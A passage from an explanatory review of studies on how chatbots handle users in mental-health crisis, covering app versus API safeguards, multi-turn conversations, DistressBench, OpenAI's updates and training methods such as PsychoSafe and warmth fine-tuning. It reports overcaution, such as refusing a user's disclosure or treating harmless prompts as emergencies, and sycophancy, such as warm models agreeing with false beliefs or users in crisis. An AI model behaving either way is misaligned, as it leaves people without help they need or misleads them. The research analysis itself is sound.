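Both general-purpose models usually expressed empathy and recommended outside help, but GPT-4o rarely asked about the person's worries. This matches the pattern in English, where several models referred people to help without inviting them to say more.

The other two models, EmoLLM and SoulChat, had extra training for counselling and scored only 1.26 and 1.25. Their replies averaged 44 and 75 Chinese characters. EmoLLM did well at exploring concerns (0.81) but never recommended outside help, and both models scored below 0.07 for assessing risk. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models learned the brief, gentle style of counselling without the skills needed in a crisis. Training on emotional conversations may do little for safety if the example replies don't show how to respond to danger.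 But the four models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of counselling data.

GPT-4o, the judge, tended to score more leniently than human experts. In a published example, a 13-year-old described self-harm and asked what to do. The reply called the behaviour a serious sign and recommended professional help, and GPT-4o gave it the point for risk assessment. The scoring guide requires the reply to ask about self-harm, suicide or violence, but GPT-4o's explanation mentions no such question. The models may therefore perform worse on this criterion than their scores indicate.

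### The same model in an app and through an API

Chatbot apps may have extra safeguards, so the replies users see there may not reflect the model's training alone. An application programming interface (API) lets developers send messages to a model without going through the app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes by putting 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, asking each question 100 times by each route.

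Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The researchers used another model to label whether each reply answered directly, and its labels matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample. Direct answers made up 77.4% of replies through the API and 62.2% in the apps. For the riskiest questions, they made up 24.8% through the API and 4.6% in the apps.

The difference between the API and the app varied by company. Claude directly answered 289 of 600 very-high-risk questions through the API and none in the app. ChatGPT gave one direct answer through the API and 35 in the app. Across all the questions, Gemini also gave direct answers slightly more often in its app.

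Direct answers are not always harmful, and a person who asks for support needs one. The next table gives the percentage of direct answers to two requests for advice, one from a user who says they are having suicidal thoughts and one from a user who asks what to recommend to someone who is having them.

| Model | About oneself, API | About oneself, app | About someone, API | About someone, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
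| ChatGPT | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 97 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama | 100 | 90 | 100 | 92 |

Grok always gave advice through the API but never in the app. In the study's example of an indirect reply to the first message, the chatbot says it cannot help with requests related to self-harm, then names an organisation that can. This treats a disclosure as if it were a harmful request, so safeguards that block dangerous answers may also block useful advice to someone in crisis.

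Several parts of an app could cause such differences. A classifier can scan the user's message or the model's answer and substitute a stock crisis notice. The app can route a sensitive message to a different model. A system prompt gives the model hidden instructions before it reads the user's message. A good reply in an app may therefore have little to do with safety training, and a crude filter may produce a bad reply even when the model would have answered well. Outsiders often can't tell whether a reply reflects the model's training or the app around it, because OpenAI and Meta have not published their apps' system prompts, although Anthropic and xAI have.

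API tests come closer to measuring the effects of training. Even without the apps' safeguards, the models answered far fewer of the riskiest questions directly, which Cantor and colleagues take as a sign that post-training has had some effect. Santos and colleagues also used APIs, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave their models no extra instructions. Their results are better evidence about the models than about what people see in the apps.

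### What a poor reply can show about training

None of these studies systematically compares calm and panicked disclosures of suicidal thoughts that carry the same risk, so they cannot show that emotional wording, or a lack of it in the training data, caused the poor replies.

The two requests for advice in the last table come closest, though by accident. One discloses the user's own suicidal thoughts and the other is an impersonal question. By either route, the models answered both directly at almost the same rate. The largest difference was nine percentage points, in Gemini's app, so there is no sign here that a personal disclosure by itself makes models withhold advice. But both messages are calmly worded, and a count of direct answers does not show whether the model responded to the danger.

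Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models were generally reliable when people stated their distress explicitly, but did worse on indirect messages, such as neutrally worded requests for information. This is also some evidence against the idea that emotional language is the main problem. A model could behave this way if it had learned to respond to explicit statements of distress, whether or not they were emotional. The messages also differ in content, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tone.

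Good replies are just as hard to interpret without seeing the training data. GPT-5-nano's low rate of harmful replies could mean that its safety training generalised from calm examples, or that it was trained directly on messages much like those in the test set.

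## Do crisis responses hold as distress builds over a conversation?

Models had trouble with single messages that only hinted at danger, and people often disclose distress through a series of such hints over a conversation. The tenant might first ask about ending the lease early, later mention that they haven't slept for a week, then say that a neighbour has agreed to keep the dog for good, and then ask whether the landlord could pay the deposit to their sister. Each message has an innocent explanation, but together they are reason enough to ask whether the tenant is safe.

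### A second distribution shift

A conversation in which distress builds can differ from safety training data in length as well as emotion. Public safety examples are often short. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix pair one prompt with one answer, although HH-RLHF includes longer dialogues. Training on short examples gives a model few cases in which the evidence of danger is spread over several messages.

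The model's own replies also become part of its input. If $u$ stands for the user's messages and $a$ for the model's answers, the fourth answer comes from the distribution

$$P(a_4 \mid u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3, a_3, u_4).$$

If a model's first three answers treated everything as housing paperwork, its fourth may be most likely to do the same. Two people who send the same four messages could get different final replies because an early answer happened to differ.

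In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation got longer. In its example, ChatGPT suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The post did not separate the effect of length from that of the user's growing distress.

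### Fewer invitations to keep talking

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* tested one model, OLMo-2-32b, in seven-turn conversations with five fictional clients. Each client disclosed the same seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, in a random order. The factors, taken from a meta-analysis, were a stressful life event, hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, self-harm without suicidal intent, past suicidal thoughts and a past suicide attempt.

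The raters were 40 American mental health professionals and three trainees. Most (88%) had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the past year. In guided sessions in July 2025, they put each disclosure into their own words, sent it to the model and marked which of five behaviours the reply showed. Santos and colleagues had used the same five behaviours for single messages. The sessions produced 829 rated replies.

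Only 14% of the replies invited the person to say more, and invitations became rarer as the disclosures mounted. The team modelled the probability $p$ of an invitation as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c - 0.61\,\frac{t - \bar{t}}{s},$$

where $t$ is the turn number, $\bar{t}$ is its average and $s$ is its standard deviation, about two turns. The term $c$ depends on the risk factor, the rater and the statement. Turns one and seven are about three standard deviations apart, so the odds of an invitation shrink to $e^{-1.83} \approx 0.16$ of their starting value. For a disclosure of self-harm, the estimated probability fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

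The model's odds of naming the danger rose by 62% roughly every two turns. Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, and 41% named a specific service, with no clear trend over the conversation. The model became less likely to offer to go on talking, but it kept answering, which is a milder withdrawal than declaring the subject off limits.

The researchers consider this a hazard. They cite clinical evidence that asking about suicide does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and they argue that a person who chose a chatbot to avoid stigma could take the change as rejection. But the raters were playing fictional clients, so the study cannot show how someone at risk would react.

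The design also does not show what caused the decline. Each turn adds a disclosure, so risk and conversation length rise together, and the results include no seven-turn conversations without risk for comparison. The model may ask fewer questions late in any conversation. Rising emotion is a less likely cause, because many of the disclosures are statements of fact, such as a job loss or a hospital stay, and their order was random.

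The study did not test whether OLMo 2's training data caused the withdrawal. The data are public, so researchers could search them for replies to similar disclosures and compare how many end with an invitation early and late in a conversation. They could then retrain the model with different examples and repeat the test. The study also tested only one model, with five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure.

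### The same messages in three formats

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the user's words the same and changed how the model received them. They wrote twelve five-message sequences. In eight, the danger rises from vague distress to an emergency, openly in four and through hints or contradictions in the other four. The remaining four are controls, which become more emotional but contain no suicidal thoughts. Three experts decided in advance how much danger each message signalled and by which message a model had to direct the user to help.

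In July and August 2026, the team ran these sequences on the consumer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and Doubao, a chatbot from ByteDance. It used three formats:

- **Latest message only:** each message went into a new chat, without the earlier ones.
- **Messages gathered:** a new chat contained all the user's messages so far, with an instruction to answer the latest while considering all of them.
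- **Ordinary conversation:** the messages arrived one at a time in a single chat, with the model's replies in between.

Two trained raters scored the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Outcome | Latest message only | Messages gathered | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate direction to help, in time | 10 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Appropriate direction to help by the third message | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
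| Direct question about safety | 23 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Suicide risk wrongly identified in controls | 7 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

On average, models in an ordinary conversation did little better than models that received only the latest message, even though they had the whole history. When they received the same history in a single prompt, they directed users to help in time far more often. The gap was already wide at the third message, where the first clear warning sign appears.

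The results behind this average differ widely between products. When the messages came as an ordinary conversation, Doubao responded in time in seven fewer of its eight sequences, Gemini in three fewer, and ChatGPT in one more. With only eight sequences per model, Gemini's drop could be chance, and only Doubao's result is convincing on its own.

The user's messages were identical in the gathered and ordinary formats, so their emotional content cannot explain the gap. So the form of a conversation can affect safety separately from emotion, at least in some products. It is less clear which part of the form matters, because the gathered prompt put all the evidence in one place, included an instruction to use it and left out the model's earlier replies. Liu and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gap to those replies, and the instruction alone might account for much of it.

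Liu and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a running record of what the user has disclosed and reassess the risk whenever a new warning sign appears. If this works, developers could improve crisis responses without new training data.

The control sequences come closer to testing the effect of emotion, because they show severe distress but no sign of suicide. Models wrongly identified suicide risk in 12% to 22% of their replies to these sequences. The format that worked best on real danger also produced the most false alarms, perhaps because a system that is better at connecting hints also connects hints that mean nothing. However, with only four control sequences, the differences between formats may be due to chance.

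### Emotion and length rise together

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who moved through five emotional stages. The users, built from 298 dialogues mostly about ethical conflicts, began mildly detached, became judgmental, expressed blame or frustration, challenged the chatbot and finally disengaged. Chatbots generally stayed polite, but their replies were more likely to become repetitive, moralising or too accommodating as the emotion escalated.

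In that design, the user's stage depends on how far the conversation has progressed, so the user is always mildest in the first fifth and most hardened in the last. The disclosures to OLMo 2 and the sequences by Liu and colleagues also add risk or distress with every turn. These experiments can't show whether a model responds worse because the user is more upset or because the conversation is longer. Separating these causes would require long conversations that stay calm and short ones that begin in distress.

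### What the 35% figure means

A model can recognise a crisis and still give an incomplete response. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also edited a model-drafted list of criteria for a good reply in each conversation and weighted the criteria by importance. Three language models judged the final reply. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%.

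Across all models and repeated runs, the final reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. In the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported that the research showed chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

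That description overstates the result. The team examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is representative, models that recognised the crisis offered no route to help in about 2% of conversations ($0.353 \times 0.055$). Most of the 35.3% are referrals that were too generic or left something out.

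The scoring rule also contributes to the figure. Judges considered only the final reply, so a model that gave a crisis number at the start and didn't repeat it could fail the criterion. In 21% of the multi-turn cases in the sample, the model had earlier offered a way to get help but left it out of its final reply. A user can scroll back to an earlier number, but may need the reminder most when the danger is greatest.

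The same rule makes it hard to say whether replies get worse over a conversation. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, nearly all of which had three user messages. On a sample of 41 longer conversations, Rein and colleagues also gave credit for anything the model had done in an earlier reply. This changed 193 of 1,500 verdicts (about 13%) from missed to met, more than twice the 5.7-point gap in scores. The lower score could therefore be largely due to models not repeating what they had already done. The longer conversations also used different scenarios, which may have been harder.

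The team wanted to find the point at which replies deteriorate, so three clinicians rated the safety of each reply in turn. They agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.03), and the team withdrew the analysis. The same clinicians agreed reasonably well when they checked final replies against specific criteria.

Models did worst on criteria that required them to do something. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those on practical steps to reduce distress. Scores barely changed with urgency, ranging from 70.0% for people planning to harm themselves to 71.9% for those already acting on such plans. Longer replies tended to score higher, but the top model's median reply was 747 words, which might be too much for someone in a panic.

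A further experiment suggests that the models were often able to do better. The team showed them pairs of replies, one that met a criterion and one that missed it. When given the criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but without it they did not consider that reply the better one. This pattern accounted for 85% of the weight the models had lost. One would expect it if preference training had rewarded other qualities, but the experiment does not show where the models' preferences came from.

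Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% for conversations classified as an escalation pattern and 0.8% for those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that the empty replies were more closely associated with agitation than with danger. The same 46 conversations failed at the same points in all three runs, which suggests a filter outside the model. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every affected conversation.

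This is the most complete form of withdrawal. The team could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model.

### What has changed since August 2025

Conversations of three, five or seven turns are much shorter than those OpenAI had in mind. A companion set to DistressBench contains 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to provoke bad replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation. The most common violation, found in 15 conversations, was agreeing with a user in crisis without intervening. The labels apply to whole conversations, and there are no short versions for comparison, so these results do not show that safety behaviour weakened as the conversations went on.

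In its October 2025 update, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, based on its own tests. ChatGPT's results in the study by Liu and colleagues are consistent with some improvement, but they cover only five messages and include no earlier version for comparison.

According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations. It found that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic, for which clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less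 clear cases.

The worst replies have apparently become rarer, but models still struggle with implied danger. The same is true of single messages, so conversation length may not be the main cause of the remaining failures. Measuring the effect of length would require a test that presents the same danger both early and late in a conversation.

### Could safety training itself cause the harm?

OpenAI was concerned that safety training weakens over a conversation. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, argue that it can also interfere with treatment. They tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which patients with post-traumatic stress revisit a traumatic memory in detail and the therapist helps them stay with the distress. They also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients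 learn to question distorted thoughts, and wrote more severe versions of 29 of those exercises.

All four models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe exposure scenarios, three of them scored 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. The models calmed patients in the middle of the exercise, offered false reassurance, inserted crisis resources and refused to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. In the CBT exercises, greater severity lowered one model's task completion rate from 92% to 71%.

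Suhas and colleagues blame the faults on safety training based on human feedback, which is plausible for some of them. Inserting a crisis number into a controlled exercise looks like a learned safety habit, which would appear more often as the scenarios became more severe.

Other explanations fit the same results:

- Prolonged exposure contradicts ordinary advice about comforting a frightened person. A model may calm the patient because the text it learned from in pretraining usually recommends this.
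- Training for general helpfulness could have the same effect, since raters tend to reward warmth and validation.
- The most severe scenarios may contain real danger, in which case a human therapist might interrupt the exercise too.
- Three language models did the scoring, and they may judge severe cases less accurately.

Comparing severity levels cannot show which of these explanations is right. That would require two versions of one model that differ only in their safety training, much like the Llama versions that Klerings and colleagues trained to study grammar. Some indirect evidence counts against a simple causal explanation. When Goel and colleagues suppressed the internal pattern behind refusals, replies to suicidal disclosures usually became no safer. By analogy, removing safety training might stop a model from interrupting the exercise without teaching it how to conduct the therapy.

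The criticism also depends on the setting. In prolonged exposure therapy, the therapist has already assessed the patient and expects the distress, so calming the patient undermines the treatment. If a stranger sends the same words to a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has made that assessment, and stopping to ask whether they are safe may be the right response. A model therefore needs information about the setting as well as the message. Safety training that teaches it to always treat severe distress as an emergency will produce the wrong response during exposure therapy.

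## Does training on distress data fix the problem, and at what cost?

Developers can add crisis examples to safety training, but a model may learn a fixed reply from them without learning when that reply is appropriate. In the clearest case, *PsychoSafe*, a model trained on the paper's dataset refused and referred users to help almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what the user had written.

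### Fourteen replies for 8,019 prompts

*PsychoSafe* aims for refusals that support the person as well as block the harm. It gathered 54,109 potentially harmful prompts from 16 public safety benchmarks and kept 8,019 that clearly belonged to one of five areas: suicide and self-harm (2,578 prompts), substance use (1,998), weapons (1,740), violence (1,377) and sexual crimes (326).

The team then wrote 14 replies by hand, each based on an established technique such as Psychological First Aid or motivational interviewing, and an expert in psychology reviewed them. Every reply supportively declines the request, offers a short calming or self-help step, names a service and closes with encouragement. Each reply is the target answer to an average of about 570 of the 8,019 prompts, so it cannot mention the details of any of them.

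The dataset's prompts come from existing benchmarks, which mostly contain requests that a model should refuse. The dataset therefore changes how a model learns to reply far more than it changes the emotional tone of the training messages. It would add few messages from people in distress, such as frightened tenants or grieving parents.

The team used the replies in two ways with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. One was a long system prompt containing the four-part structure, suggested techniques and helplines for each area, and instructions to refer to the user's own situation and to answer educational questions normally. The other was fine-tuning on 7,019 of the pairs. Because Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team used a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, to generate reasoning that led to each handwritten reply.

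A larger Qwen model judged the answers to 500 prompts that the team had kept out of training, 100 from each area.

| Version | Refused (%) | Named outside help (%) | Psychological grounding (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt | 90.6 | 64.8 | 3.38 | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| Original, PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0 | 95.2 | 4.56 | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuned, plain prompt | 100.0 | 99.8 | 3.86 | 3.37 | 82.7 |
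| Fine-tuned, PsychoSafe prompt | 99.8 | 99.1 | 3.78 | 3.38 | 82.0 |

The fine-tuned model's replies were less relevant than the original model's, and about 25% less relevant than those the original gave with the PsychoSafe prompt. Many of the low-scoring replies followed a generic crisis template. Some treated factual or harmless prompts as emergencies, and some recommended the wrong kind of service. Others mistook victims and witnesses for perpetrators, so a person who needed practical guidance after an attack could be invited to reflect on the consequences of violence.

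The overall score probably understates this problem. It counts a refusal as a success on every prompt, including those the team itself judged harmless or ambiguous, so a needless refusal can show up only in the relevance score.

The same Qwen model wrote more relevant and better-grounded replies when it was given instructions instead of fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues similarly found that putting a clinicians' protocol in the prompt greatly reduced faulty replies. The uniform training answers are therefore the most likely cause of the lost relevance. One remedy to try is fine-tuning on the prompted model's replies, which at least vary with the message.

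The judge agreed moderately with two human raters (kappas of 0.57 and 0.61 on 50 answers). This agreement is good enough for comparing versions of a model, but too low for small differences in score to be reliable.

### Two safety tests that disagree

The team also ran two public tests, SORRY-Bench and XSTest. It used SORRY-Bench's harmful requests in their original wording and in 19 altered forms, such as translations and attempts at persuasion. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that look dangerous with similar prompts that are dangerous. The table gives results as percentages, and the team used a system prompt only for the middle column.

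| Measure | Original | Original, PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench: harmful requests fulfilled | 17.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| SORRY-Bench, altered forms: fulfilled | 25.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 13.2 | 24.0 | 3.6 |
| XSTest: harmful prompts refused | 59.0 | 78.5 | 17.0 |

The prompt increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, a familiar trade-off. The fine-tuned model's results are harder to understand because it fulfilled no harmful requests on SORRY-Bench but refused only 17% of the harmful requests on XSTest, far fewer than before training.

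*PsychoSafe* attributes the second result to poor generalisation beyond the five areas in the training data. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the model also fulfilled none of the requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, many of them outside those areas.

The two tests used different judges, which could account for the conflict. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether a reply fulfils the request, while the XSTest judge checks whether it complies or refuses. A gentle message about pausing, breathing and calling a helpline contains none of the harmful content the user asked for, so the SORRY-Bench judge would mark it as safe. The XSTest judge might record the same message as compliance rather than refusal.

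If that is what happened, the low refusal rate on harmless prompts is misleading too. The fine-tuned model might be answering harmless questions with crisis advice, and the judge might be counting these empathetic deflections as answers. This is plausible because the team found that the model treated some harmless prompts as emergencies, but someone would have to sort the XSTest replies by hand to confirm it. If the judge was right, training on five areas would instead have weakened refusals elsewhere.

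Fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 84.4% to 80.2%. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, barely changed.

*PsychoSafe* does not include a model trained on the same 8,019 prompts with varied replies, which would show how much of the damage came from the template. It also lacks one trained on the same replies with calmer or more distressed prompts, which would show whether the tone of the messages matters.

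### OpenAI's October 2025 update

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI released in October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others analysed or rated the models' answers or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas (psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI), which it used to teach the model and track its performance.

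OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common for psychosis and mania, 65% less common for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. These estimates are for real use, relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5, and no outside group has verified them. OpenAI did not say how common such replies had been, so outsiders cannot work out how many users the change affected.

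Besides training the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o in mental health conversations, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These ratings are only a partial check because they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. The percentages therefore include the effects of every other difference between the two generations.

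### What the later system cards add

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for both versions and their successor. The table shows the percentage of replies that did not break the company's content policy. In the table, "mental health" means signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

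| Test | August (October card) | October (October card) | August (November card) | October (November card) | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3 | 92.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

The improvement on mental health appears in both cards and is too large to be noise. The improvement for users who express an intent to harm themselves is less certain because it was 5.9 points in the first card and zero in the second.

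OpenAI's choice of test conversations may exaggerate the gains. The company built the tests around cases where its existing models gave poor replies. A new model that makes different mistakes would do better on such a test even if it made as many mistakes overall. For the same reason, the August version's low mental health score does not prove that its earlier safety training failed to carry over from self-harm to delusions.

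The scores also measure less than the announcement implies. OpenAI describes the 92% on mental health as compliance with its desired behaviour, but the system card defines the matching score as the absence of disallowed content. A reply can avoid disallowed content without asking whether the user is safe or answering their question. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the November card gives very little detail about the tests beyond the category names.

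Neither card reports how often the model refuses benign requests. A model could pass every test in the table even if it had started offering support more readily and become less willing to discuss the lease. The October card reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small enough that they may be unrelated to the training on distress.

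GPT-5.1 Instant lost some of the October gains on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's separate early measurements in real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health, a slight decline on emotional reliance and no change on self-harm, all with low statistical confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies over a long conversation. The share of replies that followed policy on mental health was 81.8% for GPT-5.1 Instant and at least 99.9% for the next three models. On self-harm, the share rose from 84.2% to 97.6% with GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% and 91.3% with the next two. OpenAI considers the latest two models comparable. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the system card for GPT-5.5, a different model from GPT-5.5 Instant, and also saw no improvement on OpenAI's measures in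 these areas. Thezvi pointed out that these measures record only policy violations.

The company ran the GPT-5.5 Instant tests without the safeguards of the ChatGPT app, so the scores reflect the model itself. They suggest that good behaviour towards people with delusions has lasted, and that progress on self-harm has been uneven. But the tests differ from the October 2025 tests and did not include the October model.

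The outside test by Liu and colleagues cannot fill the gap because it includes no earlier version for comparison. OpenAI has also kept changing the product around the model. It introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually, though so far they cover only self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

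The October update is good evidence that a company can change how its model treats distressed users within a few months. It is hard to tell from the update whether the emotional prompts themselves helped, because the company changed the example replies, the standard of success and the surrounding safeguards at about the same time. The company also did not train a comparison model on calm versions of the examples or publish how many examples it used.

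### Training for warmth

Example replies for distressed users will usually be kind, and training on kind replies may make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the final version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They had a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies in real conversations with people to make them warmer, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The rewrites were meant to keep the content of each reply while adding empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings.

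The dataset was small, with 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues. The models trained on all of it twice, after which further training added little warmth.

The team then asked the original and warm versions 500 factual questions from each of three sets and 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human ratings. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary.

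To test the effect of the user's state, the team added a first-person statement to each question. When the statement expressed emotion, the gap between warm and original models grew to 8.87 points. Sadness accounted for most of the increase, with a gap of 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users admired the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

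When the question included a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. For example, if the tearful tenant believes the separation automatically ended the lease, a warm model would be more likely to agree, and the tenant could then owe months of rent.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

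People often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone when they want to preserve a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that warm language and this reluctance to disagree occur together in the text that models learn from. If so, fine-tuning a model to use warm phrases would also make it more likely to agree with users, even though none of the examples trained it to agree with false claims. This might also explain the effect of sadness, because people may be especially reluctant to correct someone who is upset.

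The team ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who checked only that rate would not have noticed a problem.

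For the most informative comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. The user messages and the amount of training were the same, so the difference must come from the replies. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

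This result conflicts with that of Shi and colleagues, who found that training on unaltered answers often did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which could explain part of the conflict, since that much training may have done enough harm to hide an effect of style. Their comparison is also slightly different, because an ordinary chatbot reply is already warmer than a deliberately cold one.

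Warm instructions in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by leaving the model's training alone. The trade-off may still be avoidable, because the warm dataset was not designed to teach models to be kind while correcting a mistake. Training on replies that do both, such as one that comforts the tenant and then explains that the lease still applies, might break the association between warmth and agreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

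### Choosing the style at run time

A developer could adjust each reply as the model writes it instead of setting one style for everybody. *PROSOCIALALIGN* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step method for doing this without further safety training of the main model.

They first train a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers. The differences between the copy's parameters and the original's indicate which changes make the model harmful. They keep only the largest differences and subtract them from the original. This resembles the EmoRSS correction, but it permanently changes the model's parameters rather than its activity while it reads a particular message.

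In the second step, a smaller model scores each possible next token for five qualities: empathy, sensitivity, lack of judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness. A set of weights that add up to 1 determines how much each quality counts. The probability of a token $t$ is then

$$P(t) \propto P_{\text{main}}(t)\,P_{\text{score}}(t)^{1/\beta},$$

where $P_{\text{main}}$ comes from the corrected main model, $P_{\text{score}}$ comes from the scoring model, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the scoring model more influence. Suppose that the main model gives "Sorry" a 60% chance of opening the reply and "Your" a 40% chance, while the scoring model gives them 20% and 80%. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so "Your" becomes the more likely opening, at 73%.

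Adjustable weights could, in principle, limit the downsides of warmth. A reply to the tenant could give high weight to truthfulness and helpfulness and a little to empathy, while a reply to the painkiller message could give more weight to sensitivity. But adjustable weights will not solve the problem if the system choosing them cannot tell whether emotion has changed only the tone of a message or also the risk.

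Banerjee and colleagues trained the scoring model on 20,000 prompts from a SafeRLHF dataset and about 3,500 synthetic harmful prompts, each with two safe replies. They used other models to label which reply was better on each quality. They then tested the method on five sets of harmful or sensitive prompts. One of these, ProsocialBench, has 1,400 prompts in seven categories, including mental health and self-harm.

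The scores measure how well the replies matched the chosen weights, with higher scores being better. For Llama 3, the method scored 0.858 on mental health, compared with 0.708 for stating the weights in the prompt. On self-harm, the scores were 0.806 and 0.715. The same reward models that labelled the training data also produced these scores, so the method may have learned to earn high scores from those models without writing replies that people would find better. With Mistral, another base model, a variant of the method scored higher than the main version on three of the five test sets.

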